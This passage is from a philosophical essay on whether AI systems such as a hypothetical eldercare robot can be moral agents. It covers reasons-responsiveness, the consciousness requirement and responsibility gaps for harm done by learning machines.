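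The title refers to how a language model produces text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that this is not choosing, because a choice requires an author who endorses it.

This is right, and it also counts against anyone who, like Johnson, connects freedom with indeterminism, but the random draw is only the last step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Annie refuses the tablet that makes her more comfortable, and the robot's model gives a 95% probability to keeping her secret and 5% to phoning the doctor. When she refuses her heart drug, the probabilities are reversed. The draw adds some noise, but the difference between the two cases comes from how the model processed what she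 refused. Whether that processing amounts to choosing for a reason doesn't depend on the noise, most of which operators can already remove by making the program always take the most probable token.

The fourth premise is therefore the important one. Keshet supports it partly by describing how developers train these models to predict the next token in human text. This teaches a model how words relate to one another but doesn't connect them to the world. Models that also process images or sound still rely mostly on text. He adds that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of the stage he describes, but developers now often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and is trained to favor those that score well. This doesn't give a model commitments, but it does mean that the model was shaped by more than predicting human text.

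Keshet also says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern the model's behaviour. But a description of the doctor's brain in terms of firing neurons doesn't mention reasons either, and we don't conclude from it that she has no reasons.

His other evidence is about behaviour, so people can test it. A model may say that people ought to keep their promises, and later write a justification for breaking them. Keshet says the model can't reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. That seems a fair description of a model that starts every conversation afresh. An agent with a memory could compare its two statements, withdraw one and act on the other from then on. If an agent did this reliably, this part of the argument would no longer apply to it. Keshet could still say that nothing means anything *to* the agent, but he doesn't say what a machine could do that would count against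 this claim, which makes it hard to test.

Other writers ascribe "functional free will" to agents built on language models. In their view, a system has this if it has goals, can take more than one course of action, and controls which one it takes through its own goals and judgements. This is close to List's account of control. Annie's robot could qualify if it considered phoning, waiting and persuading, then tried persuasion because it expected that to work. The best explanation of its action would then mention its goal and its options.

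Functional free will is a reasonable answer to Johnson, because it gives a clear sense in which the robot's own intention makes a difference. It doesn't fully answer Keshet, who wants the agent to own its choices as well as control them. It also isn't specific to morality. An agent playing a video game could have functional free will when it decides whether to dig for gold or build a shelter. Acting for moral reasons may require this kind of freedom, but a robot could have it and still give no weight to Annie's privacy.

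### Giving itself the law

Keshet's idea that agents must own their commitments has an older relative in Kant's ethics. Kant thought that people are autonomous when the moral law that binds them comes from their own reason. Someone who tells the truth only because of an order or a reward does what morality requires, but not autonomously. The corresponding argument about machines would be:

1. A moral agent must be bound by a law that its own reason gives it.
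2. A machine that its designers have bound to good conduct follows a law that they gave it.
3. So such a machine is not a moral agent.

Whether a machine can act for moral reasons depends on why the moral law has authority for it. Being unable to misbehave doesn't by itself disqualify the machine. Kant thought that a "holy will", such as God's, couldn't act against the moral law, and he didn't think less of it for that.

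Designers could even build in Kant's test of whether everybody could act on the same principle. Suppose the robot considers promising Annie secrecy just to get her to talk. Its module could work out that if every robot did this, nobody would confide in robots. But the module would run this test only because someone had installed it, and it would run a ridiculous test in the same way if someone installed that instead.

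People can inherit principles and still make them their own. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) says that moral autonomy requires the ability to choose the principles and goals that guide one's life, whereas autonomous weapons inherit their goals from us. But Annie's doctor may have inherited her honesty from her mother. It is still the doctor's own if she has come to see why honesty matters and could give up any part of it she couldn't defend.

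A robot would also have to be able to reject its rules, which creates a difficulty for its designers. If it can, they haven't bound it to good conduct, but if it can't, its good conduct isn't autonomous. They could partly avoid this by limiting what the robot does but not what it concludes. It might decide that a rule about Annie's privacy was mistaken and say so, while a filter still stopped it from breaking the rule. Prisoners are still moral agents, even though prison limits what they can do in much the same way.

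Formosa and colleagues require a fully autonomous agent to have its own values, be able to reflect on them critically, and hold attitudes such as self-respect. A language model doesn't acquire self-respect by producing the words "I respect myself". Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems with people who grew up under strong oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise.

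That may be a good reason to deny that these systems are fully autonomous, but moral agency seems to require less than full autonomy. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband in everything can still keep a promise to a friend for good reasons. Formosa and colleagues also use Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He is hardly directing his own life, but if someone else fell in and he gave her the water, he would deserve praise.

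*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) accepts that moral agents must be both reasons-responsive and autonomous, but argues that artificial agents are not normally both. A machine can respond to moral reasons by deferring to somebody else's moral judgement, but then it isn't responsible for what it does. The solution Gudmunsen finds most promising is to let artificial agents evolve, as humans did. This would remove the designer, but it might produce agents with very little morality, since evolution also produced wasps that lay their eggs in living caterpillars.

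### Virtue needs practice

Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor are closer to Aristotle than to Kant. They treat moral understanding as an embodied virtue developed through practice. The argument against machines is that people learn to see what a situation calls for, and to respond well, by living among others in a vulnerable body. A machine has not lived like this, so it lacks moral understanding.

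The robot is embodied in some senses of the word. It has sensors and arms, and it can practise. If it has visited Annie every morning for a year, it has had more practice with her than a new nurse. But it has never been ill, ashamed or afraid, whereas a nurse who has been a patient knows from experience why it matters that people knock before they come in.

People can also understand harms they haven't suffered. For example, people born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that it is wrong to hurt others. But they have known fear and disappointment, while a machine may never have experienced anything, so their example doesn't show that moral understanding is possible without any experience.

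The argument also generalises from how humans acquire moral understanding to how anything must acquire it. Wallach and Vallor themselves don't seem to rule out machines acquiring it as humans do. Passamonti reports that they favour hybrid systems, which combine programmed principles with learning from data, as the way to genuine artificial moral agents.

Their view suggests that a system that learned ethics from books should do well when a writer has already picked out what matters, and worse in ordinary life, where relevant and irrelevant details are mixed together. Kilov and colleagues' experiments, which used stories with and without irrelevant details, weakly support this prediction.

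### Testing Annie's robot for reasons

Semler's three parts of reasons-responsiveness are a more direct test of whether moral reasons guide the robot. Suppose Annie refuses a tablet and asks the robot not to tell anyone. She doesn't mention privacy, but she remarks that her doctor plays bridge with her sister.

The robot might have an ethics module like the Andersons', with scores for preventing harm and respecting autonomy. Its sensitivity would then depend on whoever or whatever supplied the scores. The module has no column for bridges, so it would not register a remark about a bridge unless another part of the robot had converted the remark into a score.

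The module does a little better at recognizing reasons, because a low score for autonomy counts against phoning the doctor. But its designers decided that it should. If they had added a column for a morally irrelevant fact, such as the number of vowels in her name, the module would have counted that too.

The robot does best at regulative control. If the tablet turns out to be the patient's heart drug, the scores change, and so does the decision. This control is real, but it covers only the few considerations that have a column in the robot's table of scores.

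A committee of language-model personas would be much more likely to notice the remark about bridge, because its members read ordinary conversation. One of them might argue against phoning because the doctor could let something slip to Annie's sister. That would be good evidence that the committee recognizes the reason, but only if nobody had told the persona to defend privacy.

The committee is weakest in regulative control. Deliberation made the agents in the clinic experiment less sensitive to changes in the facts, and fixed voting weights would make a committee even less responsive.

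Each part needs its own test:

| Part | Test | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Annie mentions the bridge games in passing, among remarks about the weather | Connect the games with her request for secrecy |
| Recognition of reasons | Engineers remove every instruction to defend privacy | Still count the risk of gossip against phoning |
| Regulative control | Annie gives a good reason, and on another day an equally confident bad one | Drop the plan to phone if she has already told her doctor, but not if her horoscope advises against it |

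The third test matters because a robot that changes its mind whenever anyone objects is giving in to pressure rather than responding to reasons. The engineers could also check the reasons the robot gives. If it says it kept quiet because of the bridge games, they could run the same case with a doctor who has never met Annie's sister. If the risk of gossip really influenced the decision, the robot should now be more willing to phone.

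A module like the Andersons' would fail the first test without help, but a committee might pass all three. If it kept passing in new and varied cases, that would be good evidence that moral considerations guide the robot's actions, even though its makers designed it that way. The engineers should also give the same tests to a single copy of the model. If that copy did better than the committee, the committee's discussion would be making the robot less responsive to reasons.

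## Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Suppose Annie's robot passes all of those tests. It might still feel nothing about her distress, however tactfully it responded.

Many philosophers accept a consciousness requirement, the claim that only a being with phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, can be a moral agent. This would rule out a robot that has no such experience. The requirement is that a being have the capacity for consciousness, and it can meet this without being conscious of everything it does. A driver who jumps a red light while daydreaming may not have been conscious of the light, but she is still a moral agent, and most people would blame her.

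### What feeling might add

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma points out that people and dogs both act, but only people can deliberate on reasons. According to Formosa and colleagues, he thinks a moral agent must be able to deliberate freely and understand moral rules, and that both abilities depend on consciousness.

The view that a moral agent must be conscious fits how deliberation seems from the inside. When Annie's doctor wonders whether to break a confidence, she is aware of one consideration and then another, and it is hard to imagine this happening without anyone being aware of them. But a program can also compare considerations and act on the result, so anyone who holds this view has to explain what experience adds to the comparison.

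In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines a moral version of the philosophers' zombie, which gives to charity, protects the weak or betrays its friends just as people do, but never feels pleasure, empathy or guilt. Suppose a woman asks the zombie to get off her foot because it is hurting her, and the zombie moves. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave.

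Véliz thinks feeling works in people as an "internal moral lab". Someone who considers injuring another person remembers what injury is like and flinches. She argues that a being that feels nothing can't value anything or act for moral reasons, because its "values" could only be a list of items with numbers attached. She thinks a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, but it needn't have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. If she is right, the top two steps of Moor's scale are one step, because nothing could recognise and resolve ethical problems without being able to feel.

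Véliz also points to things algorithms can't do. Some of them find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by looking for people who are poor or traumatised, and they can't wonder whether this is right or look for a better job. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. This was a fair description of most software in 2021, but language models now often change their answers when given an argument, sometimes even a bad one. These limits also have little to do with consciousness, because a zombie behaves exactly like a human and so would resign from the college if a human in its place would. The case of the foot is a better test of the requirement, because there the zombie does everything right and lacks only the feeling.

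According to Semler, Raffaele Rodogno argues that someone who had never felt a moral emotion would miss part of what "wrong" means. He compares moral concepts with colours. A blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light from anything she touches can say that a tomato is red and draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she can't grasp why one colour is calming and another isn't, because that depends on how the colours look.

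### Believing and wanting without feeling

Semler replies by asking whether each of the four capacities on her checklist could exist without experience. The first, intentional action, requires beliefs, desires and intentions.

Her examples are deliberately mundane. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country. This belief affects what she does, since she takes her passport when she goes to Zurich, but having it doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and behind that desire is a more general one to share what she knows. Neither desire feels like anything. Ambre can intend to raise her arm without noticing the intention.

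Most theories of belief and desire allow for having both without consciousness. On a popular view that goes back to Hume, for example, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, regardless of how it feels. Some theories connect desire with pleasure, but Semler answers that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, because a cause is distinct from its effect.

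The examples show that a particular belief or desire need not come with a feeling, but Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious, so the examples don't show that a being with no feelings at all could have beliefs and desires. A critic could say that Kaitlyn's belief is a belief only because she can bring it to mind, and that a robot's record of the same fact is no more a belief than an entry in an atlas. But an atlas doesn't act on its entries. If the robot's record guides what it plans and says as Kaitlyn's belief guides her, the critic has to explain why that isn't enough to make the record a belief.

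In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. But she denies that their lack of consciousness is the obstacle to moral agency.

### Knowing about pain from the outside

Many concepts, like subtraction, clearly don't depend on any particular experience. The same seems true of some concepts that matter in ethics, such as equality and democracy. Others are more closely tied to experience, but Semler thinks people can have them without having had the experience. For example, a person who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough and what it is for.

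Pain is the hard case, and Semler responds that people have two concepts of it. The first-personal concept includes how pain feels, and people use the third-personal one when they think about somebody else's pain. A being with only the third-personal concept could know that pain changes how people behave, that those in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad. She argues that this is enough for the being to know its obligations. Its grasp of the concept would be incomplete, as everyone's grasp of every concept is.

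Semler similarly replies to Rodogno that it would be strange to say the blind woman lacks the concept of red just because she can't make a few of the usual inferences. The woman may even be able to make them in another way. She can learn that blue calms people and find out what happens in their brains when it does. She could guess that red suggests anger because people associate it with blood and fire. Rodogno also argues that children need emotions to acquire the concept of wrongness, and Semler answers that a machine might learn it from definitions and examples.

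This is convincing about the blind woman, who surely has the concept of red. But her ability to talk about colour also depends on people who can see. If nobody had ever seen anything, there would be frequencies of light but no talk of calming blues for her to learn. A nonconscious robot would depend on conscious beings in the same way for its concept of pain. The robot could still have the concept, since most people depend on physicists for their concept of an atom, but it would be learning about something it could never check for itself.

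### Feeling the pull of a reason

Semler's third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. People often notice such dangers through feelings, but somebody can also tell Aleks about the bystander, or he can work out the danger himself.

Véliz's zombie doesn't seem to need feelings for this either. It believes that its foot is causing the woman pain and that causing pain is wrong, and it wants to avoid doing wrong, so it moves. On Semler's account, the woman's pain is its reason for moving.

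Véliz would say that the zombie only *seems* to respond to her reason, because an agent has to feel the pull of a reason to respond to it. She also warns that algorithms pursue stand-ins for moral goals. For example, a machine programmed never to make people cry would not vaccinate children. This is a good objection to a crude rule, but not to the zombie, which by definition would vaccinate a child whenever a sensible person would.

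Semler accepts that feelings usually help people notice reasons quickly and take them seriously, but she denies that they are necessary. If we learned that no feelings had influenced a woman's thoughtful and flexible moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been ignoring reasons. A nurse at the end of a double shift may be too tired to feel anything for her last patient, yet still sit with him because he is frightened. Feelings can also make people act worse. Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argued that armed robots might behave better than soldiers partly because they would have no fear or frustration.

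Even granting all this, one could still ask what would motivate a nonconscious agent to do the right thing. People enjoy helping and feel guilty when they don't. Véliz appeals to Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without sentiments or passions.

Semler's first answer is that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the theory that people always act for their own benefit. Somebody who helps a friend purely for the friend's sake isn't doing it for the pleasant feeling. Kantians go further and think that moral action shouldn't depend on feelings at all. But this answer is incomplete, because a person's aim may differ from what moves her to act. She may want only to help her friend and still be moved by the sympathy she feels.

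Her other answer is better. A nonconscious agent could have desires, including a desire for other people to be well. It might have fewer selfish desires than humans, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. Hume's point that beliefs motivate action only when combined with desires is no objection to an agent that has both. Véliz's argument also depends on the claim that a desire has to be felt, and Thea's wish for a marker is some evidence against that.

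### How much experience does understanding need?

The consciousness requirement is most plausible for moral understanding. Although Semler notes that none of Hills's six tests mentions feelings, people seem to understand the harm they do to others by drawing on their own experience, and a robot without consciousness would have no experience to draw on.

Semler replies that moral understanding depends less on people's own experience than it seems to. If someone who has been sad told a friend with depression that she therefore understood it, the friend could reasonably object. A man can understand why it matters how women are treated at work without having been a woman, and saying he can't would excuse him too easily. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

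But everyone in Semler's examples has felt some pleasure and pain, which is all Véliz requires. People who worry about octopuses may not know what octopus pain is like, but they probably assume it is bad in roughly the way their own pain is.

Semler admits she hasn't shown that understanding is possible without this "kernel" of experience. No known being has moral understanding but no consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, and how having felt some pain helps someone understand the rest of morality.

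One way to approach the first question is to keep asking for reasons until there are none left. Suppose Annie asks the robot why it got off her foot, and it says that it was hurting her. If she asks why that matters, it can say that pain is bad for whoever feels it. A human would say much the same and, if Annie kept asking, would soon have nothing to add except that pain just *is* bad. The human's explanation is no longer than the robot's, but the human has better grounds for the last step because she has felt pain, while the robot has to rely on what other people say about it.

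People often take one another's word for things, but they don't usually do so for everything in a whole area of life. A woman who has never found anything funny could learn about comedy entirely from critics. She might predict very accurately which films will make audiences laugh, and even explain why, but it would still be odd to call her a good judge of comedy. A robot would be in a similar position if nothing mattered to it and it had learned what matters entirely from beings to whom things do matter. This seems to be the best argument for the kernel.

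A robot's inability to feel pain is a better reason for denying that it fully understands morality than for denying that it could be responsible. If a man knows that noise is agony for a colleague with a migraine and drums on his desk anyway, he can't excuse himself by saying that he has never had a migraine. He is blameworthy because he knew the noise would hurt. Semler describes a zombie, a being with no conscious experience, that has hurt someone. It knows that this was wrong, can explain why and offers to compensate the victim, but it doesn't know what being hurt feels like. She can't see why that gap should stop people from holding it responsible.

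### Psychopaths and autistic people

The zombie is imaginary, so philosophers have looked for real people who know about morality but lack the usual feelings. They have mostly discussed psychopaths and autistic people, and they disagree about what each group shows.

Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but deliberate about morality and make moral judgements, so moral agency can't depend on empathy. Elisa Aaltola replied that "empathy" covers both cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, and affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. According to the research she relies on, autistic people tend to have low cognitive empathy and high affective empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse. Aaltola concludes that moral agency needs affective empathy, which psychopaths lack. If she is right, moral agents must be conscious,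 since nobody can share a feeling without having feelings.

If Aaltola's description is right, Kennett's argument fails, because autistic people have the kind of empathy that might matter. (Autistic people differ too much for either description to fit them all.) But Aaltola's own argument works only if psychopaths aren't moral agents and their lack of affective empathy is the reason.

Semler questions whether psychopaths really fail to be moral agents and, if they do, whether their lack of affective empathy is the reason. They may fully understand that cruelty is wrong and not care, which would make them bad moral agents. If they aren't moral agents, the cause may instead be their many problems with governing their own behaviour rationally. A robot with no affective empathy wouldn't have to share those problems, so it would be a much better test of whether moral agency requires such empathy.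 But nobody has yet built a robot that has everything else a moral agent needs.

Véliz uses the example of psychopaths to answer the claim that a sufficiently intelligent algorithm would be a moral agent. Some psychopaths are very intelligent and can report accurately what others think is wrong, but they have no moral convictions of their own. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence is enough, but it doesn't show that sentience is necessary, because psychopaths are sentient. Véliz suggests that they may be less sentient than other people, citing evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But tolerating pain isn't the same as having less experience in general, and a correlation doesn't show whether one trait causes the other or something else causes both.

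Whether a moral agent must respond to moral reasons is a separate question from whether it must be phenomenally conscious, as the philosopher Neil Levy's views show. Véliz cites him for the view that psychopaths aren't full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. According to Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Levy also thinks that phenomenal consciousness is entirely unnecessary for moral responsibility, and that only access consciousness matters. Madva disagrees with him about phenomenal consciousness, but Levy's two views are consistent, because someone can exclude psychopaths for how they handle reasons without excluding a zombie that handles reasons well.

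### Is it the real thing?

Even if each step of Semler's argument seems reasonable, the result may look like a watered-down moral agent. Her robot acts without feeling, uses the concept of pain without knowing what pain is like, and weighs reasons without feeling moved by them. One could say that such a robot is useful but shouldn't be called a moral agent.

She replies that the robot still fits her original definition, because it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. An opponent who insists that only *conscious* intentional actions make someone a genuine source of moral action has to say what is special about them, and may also have to conclude that people aren't acting as moral agents when they act without thinking. Yet a man who grabs a stranger's child out of the road before he has had time to feel anything has surely done something good.

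This reply is weaker against theories that base responsibility on emotion. Some philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, explain responsibility through attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. For them, a being that couldn't feel guilt would be missing something central. Semler suggests that they might even use her robot to support their theories, by arguing that if it seems wrong to call the robot responsible, this may be because responsibility depends on emotion.

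She offers two ways to read her conclusion. On the stronger reading, a robot with all four capacities would be a moral agent, whether or not it was conscious. On the weaker one, she has only shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. Her arguments support the weaker reading better, given what she concedes about the kernel of experience. So she goes too far when she writes that arguments against artificial moral agency that rely on consciousness "are untenable". Those arguments are incomplete, because their proponents still have to explain what experience contributes that nothing else could. The comparison with the woman who learned about comedy from critics suggests that such an explanation might be possible.

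### Jobs that need more than a moral agent

If Semler is right and somebody builds a moral agent that isn't conscious, it might seem that people should be indifferent between it and a human with the same skills. Patients have no reason to prefer one of two human doctors who are equally competent and equally capable of moral judgement, and preferring a human doctor to an equally good robot would look like prejudice.

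In her thesis, Semler argues that it isn't always prejudice. She compares two cases:

- **The mechanic.** Mel's car has broken down, and she wants to get home to her sick cat. The mechanic has to decide whether it would be fair to let her jump the queue.
- **The commander.** Eleanor is a soldier, and her commander has to decide whether to send her on a mission that may kill her.

Mel needs someone who will consider her request fairly and answer for the decision, and a nonconscious moral agent could do both. Semler thinks this isn't enough for Eleanor, because soldiers in a unit need to feel that they are in it together, and a commander who sends one of them to her death should have to live with that decision.

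Two differences, in moral status and in feeling, explain these judgements. First, Semler assumes that only conscious beings are moral patients, so a nonconscious agent could wrong people, but they couldn't wrong it. With no interests of its own to weigh against its obligations, the agent would have to let itself be destroyed to prevent even a minor violation of a person's rights, unless this would harm someone else. Second, the agent could know that breaking a promise would upset Annie and count this as a reason to keep it, but it would never feel upset or sorry itself.

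These differences limit the relationships such an agent could have. Semler imagines that Bert behaves lovingly towards Ernie but feels nothing for him. If Ernie found out, he would conclude that the relationship had never been what he thought. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, say they love it. Semler doesn't doubt their feelings and accepts that the chatbot may do them good, but she compares the relationship to a fan's love for a celebrity. Unlike Replika, a nonconscious moral agent would take its obligations seriously, so people could trust it with a secret, but it still couldn't be a friend in the full sense.

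The differences also affect what people can expect after something goes wrong. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can do everything that guilt leads a person to do. They say it can accept that it was at fault, make amends and change the practices that led to the harm. Semler agrees, but thinks that after an oil spill, for example, people also want somebody to feel terrible about it.

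Semler applies the same reasoning to juries. She thinks jurors should be the defendant's equals in the moral community, and that nonconscious agents wouldn't be, even if they were impartial. She also draws on an argument by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson that some decisions are legitimate only if those who make them could also be subject to them. An artificial juror doesn't meet this condition, because it never has to fear going to prison.

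Her reasons apply to some humans too, since a human commander who felt nothing for his soldiers would fail Eleanor in the same way as a robot. The thesis compares human agents with artificial ones, but a later summary, *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025), compares conscious agents with nonconscious ones. The later comparison is better because it makes clear that the objection isn't to what the agent is made of. It may still not be precise enough, since the unfeeling commander is conscious. Eleanor seems to want a commander who cares about her, and being conscious is only part of that.

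Some people might not want this. Elsewhere in her thesis, Semler grants, of present-day AI systems, that an employee might prefer to have a machine decide whether to fire her, and that the employee should get to choose. Annie could likewise have good reasons to confide in something that would never pity her. For the daily tablets, the robot's job is much like the mechanic's. But if the question were whether to stop treating her heart condition and let her die, she might well want someone who would grieve to take part in the decision.

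### An agent that nobody can wrong

Semler's first difference depends on the possibility of a moral agent that isn't a moral patient, which philosophers have usually dismissed. Himma wrote that moral agents are "usually, if not always" patients as well. Floridi and Sanders thought such an agent "utterly unrealistic" because nothing could ever affect it.

Formosa and colleagues think that AI could be the exception. Such a robot wouldn't have to be invulnerable. Annie could scratch it, insult it or throw it down the stairs. But on the view they find plausible, something can be bad *for* a being only if that being can consciously register that its interests have suffered. This need not involve pain. They mention a "philosophical Vulcan", named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*, who has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences but is still conscious of having its interests frustrated.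 On this view, the Vulcan would be a moral patient, unlike a robot with no conscious experience.

They also reject the common analogy that people may be wrongly excluding machines from moral consideration, as they once did animals. The case for animals rests largely on the fact that many of them are conscious, as humans are. A bear has experience even though it can't reason about ethics, so the same case wouldn't cover a machine that could reason about ethics but had no experience.

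Whether something can be a moral agent without being a moral patient depends on two claims: that moral agents need not be conscious and that moral patients must be. Himma would deny the first, and Formosa and colleagues only explore what would follow if it were true. The second is also open to dispute, since some people think that ecosystems deserve moral consideration for their own sake.

Semler's own argument makes the second claim harder to defend. To show that a nonconscious robot could act, she gives it real desires. And many philosophers think that a life can go better or worse in ways that don't depend on experience. A woman whose friends secretly despise her is arguably worse off, even if she never finds out. If frustrated desires can be bad for her without affecting how she feels, it isn't obvious why they couldn't be bad for the robot. Semler mentions a version of this problem from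 the philosopher Gwen Bradford. Anyone who thinks that some of what is good for us doesn't depend on experience needs to explain why things can be good or bad only for conscious beings. Semler puts a very similar challenge to defenders of the consciousness requirement.

It is also uncertain which machines lack consciousness. Véliz wrote in 2021 that engineers were far from building sentient algorithms, and she suspected that sentience might require a living body, with a heart that beats faster during excitement. But *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (Sebo and Long, 2023) argues that by 2030 some AI systems will have a non-negligible chance of being conscious, given the evidence, and that people owe moral consideration to any being with such a chance. If Annie's robot is one of those systems, she can't assume that throwing it down the stairs would wrong nobody, even if she is unsure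 whether it could be a moral agent.

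## Who is responsible when such a machine does wrong?

The robot can harm Annie. Suppose it tells her neighbour about her heart condition, which she had kept to herself, because it has learned over several months that the neighbour usually collects her prescriptions. Soon the whole building knows. Annie would blame a human carer who did this, but she may struggle to find anyone to blame when the robot does it. The engineers tested it for a year and never saw it give away a secret, the agency that rents it out followed the manufacturer's instructions, and her daughter only switched it on.

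### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. In a passage that List quotes, Matthias says people have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine keeps learning, he argues, they can't predict its behaviour even in principle, so they can't be responsible for it. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept the gap.

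List prefers a more exact definition from another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich. There is a responsibility gap when:

1. a "merely minimal agent", something that can act but isn't responsible for what it does, performs some action;
2. nobody else is fully responsible for that action;
3. a normal human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

If the robot isn't a moral agent, its gossip meets the first and third conditions, so any dispute will be about the second. The third condition excludes cases like the heart drug that a pharmacist had recorded as a vitamin. A human carer wouldn't be to blame in that case either, so there is no gap.

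Himmelreich admits that his definition covers animals too. A bear that takes a camper's food leaves a responsibility gap, since a person who did the same would be a thief. Few people worry about this, so a gap isn't always a serious problem.

List doubts, against Matthias, that unpredictability is enough to excuse manufacturers and operators, and he seems to be right. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park can't predict whom it will attack, but he is plainly responsible for the attack. Similarly, the makers of Annie's robot could have foreseen that a robot that learns whom to talk to might tell the wrong person something private, even though they couldn't have foreseen this conversation with this neighbour. If they did nothing about that risk, they are to blame. There is a responsibility gap only if everyone took reasonable care and the robot gave her secret away anyway. This will sometimes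 happen, because reasonable care doesn't prevent every accident, but less often than Matthias's argument suggests.

### Blaming whatever is left

A robot isn't guilty just because no human deserves the blame, and neither is the hurricane in List's example. People may still want to blame the robot.

List thinks there is still an important difference between a hurricane and an agent. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was careless throughout and had terrible safety procedures, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. The courts were looking for guilty individuals, but much of the fault lay in how the company worked as a whole. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have corrected this mismatch.

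That answer works only if the company had moral judgement, information and control, the capacities that List thinks responsibility requires. The missing blame gives people a reason to look at the company, but doesn't by itself make the company a proper target. Likewise, the gap left by Annie's robot is a good reason to find out what the robot can do, though it may turn out to be no more responsible than the bear.

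### The people behind the machine

List says that humans can be responsible for what a machine does by operating it, authorising its use or designing it. In Annie's case, several people and organisations played these roles.

| Role | Who played it | What would put them at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | The agency's technician, who checks on the robot every week | Seeing in its log that it had repeated a private remark, and leaving it on |
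| Authorising | The agency that owns the robot and the regulator that approved it | Approving it for private homes without asking how it handles secrets |
| Designing | The manufacturer and its programmers | Testing it only with patients who had no visitors |

List holds operators responsible for harm they cause only if they act knowingly, willingly and without coercion, so Annie's daughter is probably not responsible. The others have a duty to take care before the robot goes into use, and perhaps to put things right afterwards.

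He adds that the combined responsibility of these people may not match what a human carer would have had. For example, the technician, the agency and the manufacturer might each have been only slightly careless, even though the betrayal was serious. But two men who push a car off a cliff together can each be fully responsible, so blame isn't a fixed quantity that people divide up. Himmelreich's definition is better on this point because it depends only on whether anyone is fully responsible, not on the sum of their shares.

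To find out who was careless, investigators need to know what happened inside the robot. Alan Winfield, who built the dithering rescue robot, and Marina Jirotka have proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" that, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would continuously record sensor readings and the robot's internal state. In Annie's case, it might show whether the robot classed her diagnosis as private but ignored that, or never classed it as private. Different people could well be responsible for these two faults.

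### A licence for moral machines

List wants to prevent the responsibility gap from arising. He proposes that regulators allow an autonomous system in a high-stakes setting only if the system is itself a responsible moral agent or a legal representative takes full responsibility for it. Assets or insurance should back this arrangement, and society would decide which settings count as high-stakes. He aims to stop people from escaping liability for a risky decision by handing it to a machine.

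It would be hard to show that a machine meets the first condition. List describes two ways to build a moral machine. If engineers program it with moral rules, regulators can more easily check that it will obey them, but nobody knows how to write down morality in full. If engineers train it on a large set of moral decisions, it may judge more like people do, but its reliability is harder to verify in advance. So the machines that seem most capable of moral judgement may be the hardest to license.

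Where engineers can't build a responsible machine, List suggests strict liability, which already applies in the food industry. The owner or operator would pay for any harm the machine did, even if nobody had been careless. He expects this to encourage safer machines and lead owners to buy insurance.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's article, rejects both conditions. It argues that requiring machines to be moral is too demanding, because such machines may never be feasible and people would lose a great deal by waiting for them. Human doctors often misdiagnose and injure patients. A diagnostic system that did better would be worth having even if it couldn't reason about ethics, and regulators could monitor it and take it off the market if it became dangerous.

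Suppose, with invented numbers, that human carers make a serious medication mistake in 3 of every 10,000 visits and robots make one in 1 of every 10,000. A rule that barred robots from this work until they became moral agents would leave two more patients harmed per 10,000 visits. It would be hard to justify that harm to those patients on grounds of accountability.

List could reply that his rule wouldn't keep the robots out, since a legal representative could answer for them. But the comment also objects to the transfer of liability, for several reasons:

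- It is unfair. The gap exists because nobody is fully responsible, and the transfer makes somebody pay as if he were.
- The harms could be much larger than those for which the law already imposes strict liability. A bad batch of food doesn't do as much damage as a mistaken military strike.
- The comparison with companies fails. A company consists of its members, and some of them have agreed to answer for it. Nobody stands in that relation to a medical system that keeps changing after its makers have sold it.
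- It isn't necessary. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate everyone whom medical AI harms, without holding anyone liable.

The last objection is the strongest, because it shows that a victim can be compensated without anyone finding a culprit. The objection about fairness is weaker. If the agency knows the terms before it rents out the first robot and earns money from every visit, paying for the occasional disaster is a cost of doing business and doesn't imply that the agency did anything wicked. Strict liability would be unfair if people treated it as proof of guilt. The comment is right that List sometimes seems to use strict liability to fill a gap in moral responsibility, which money can't fill.

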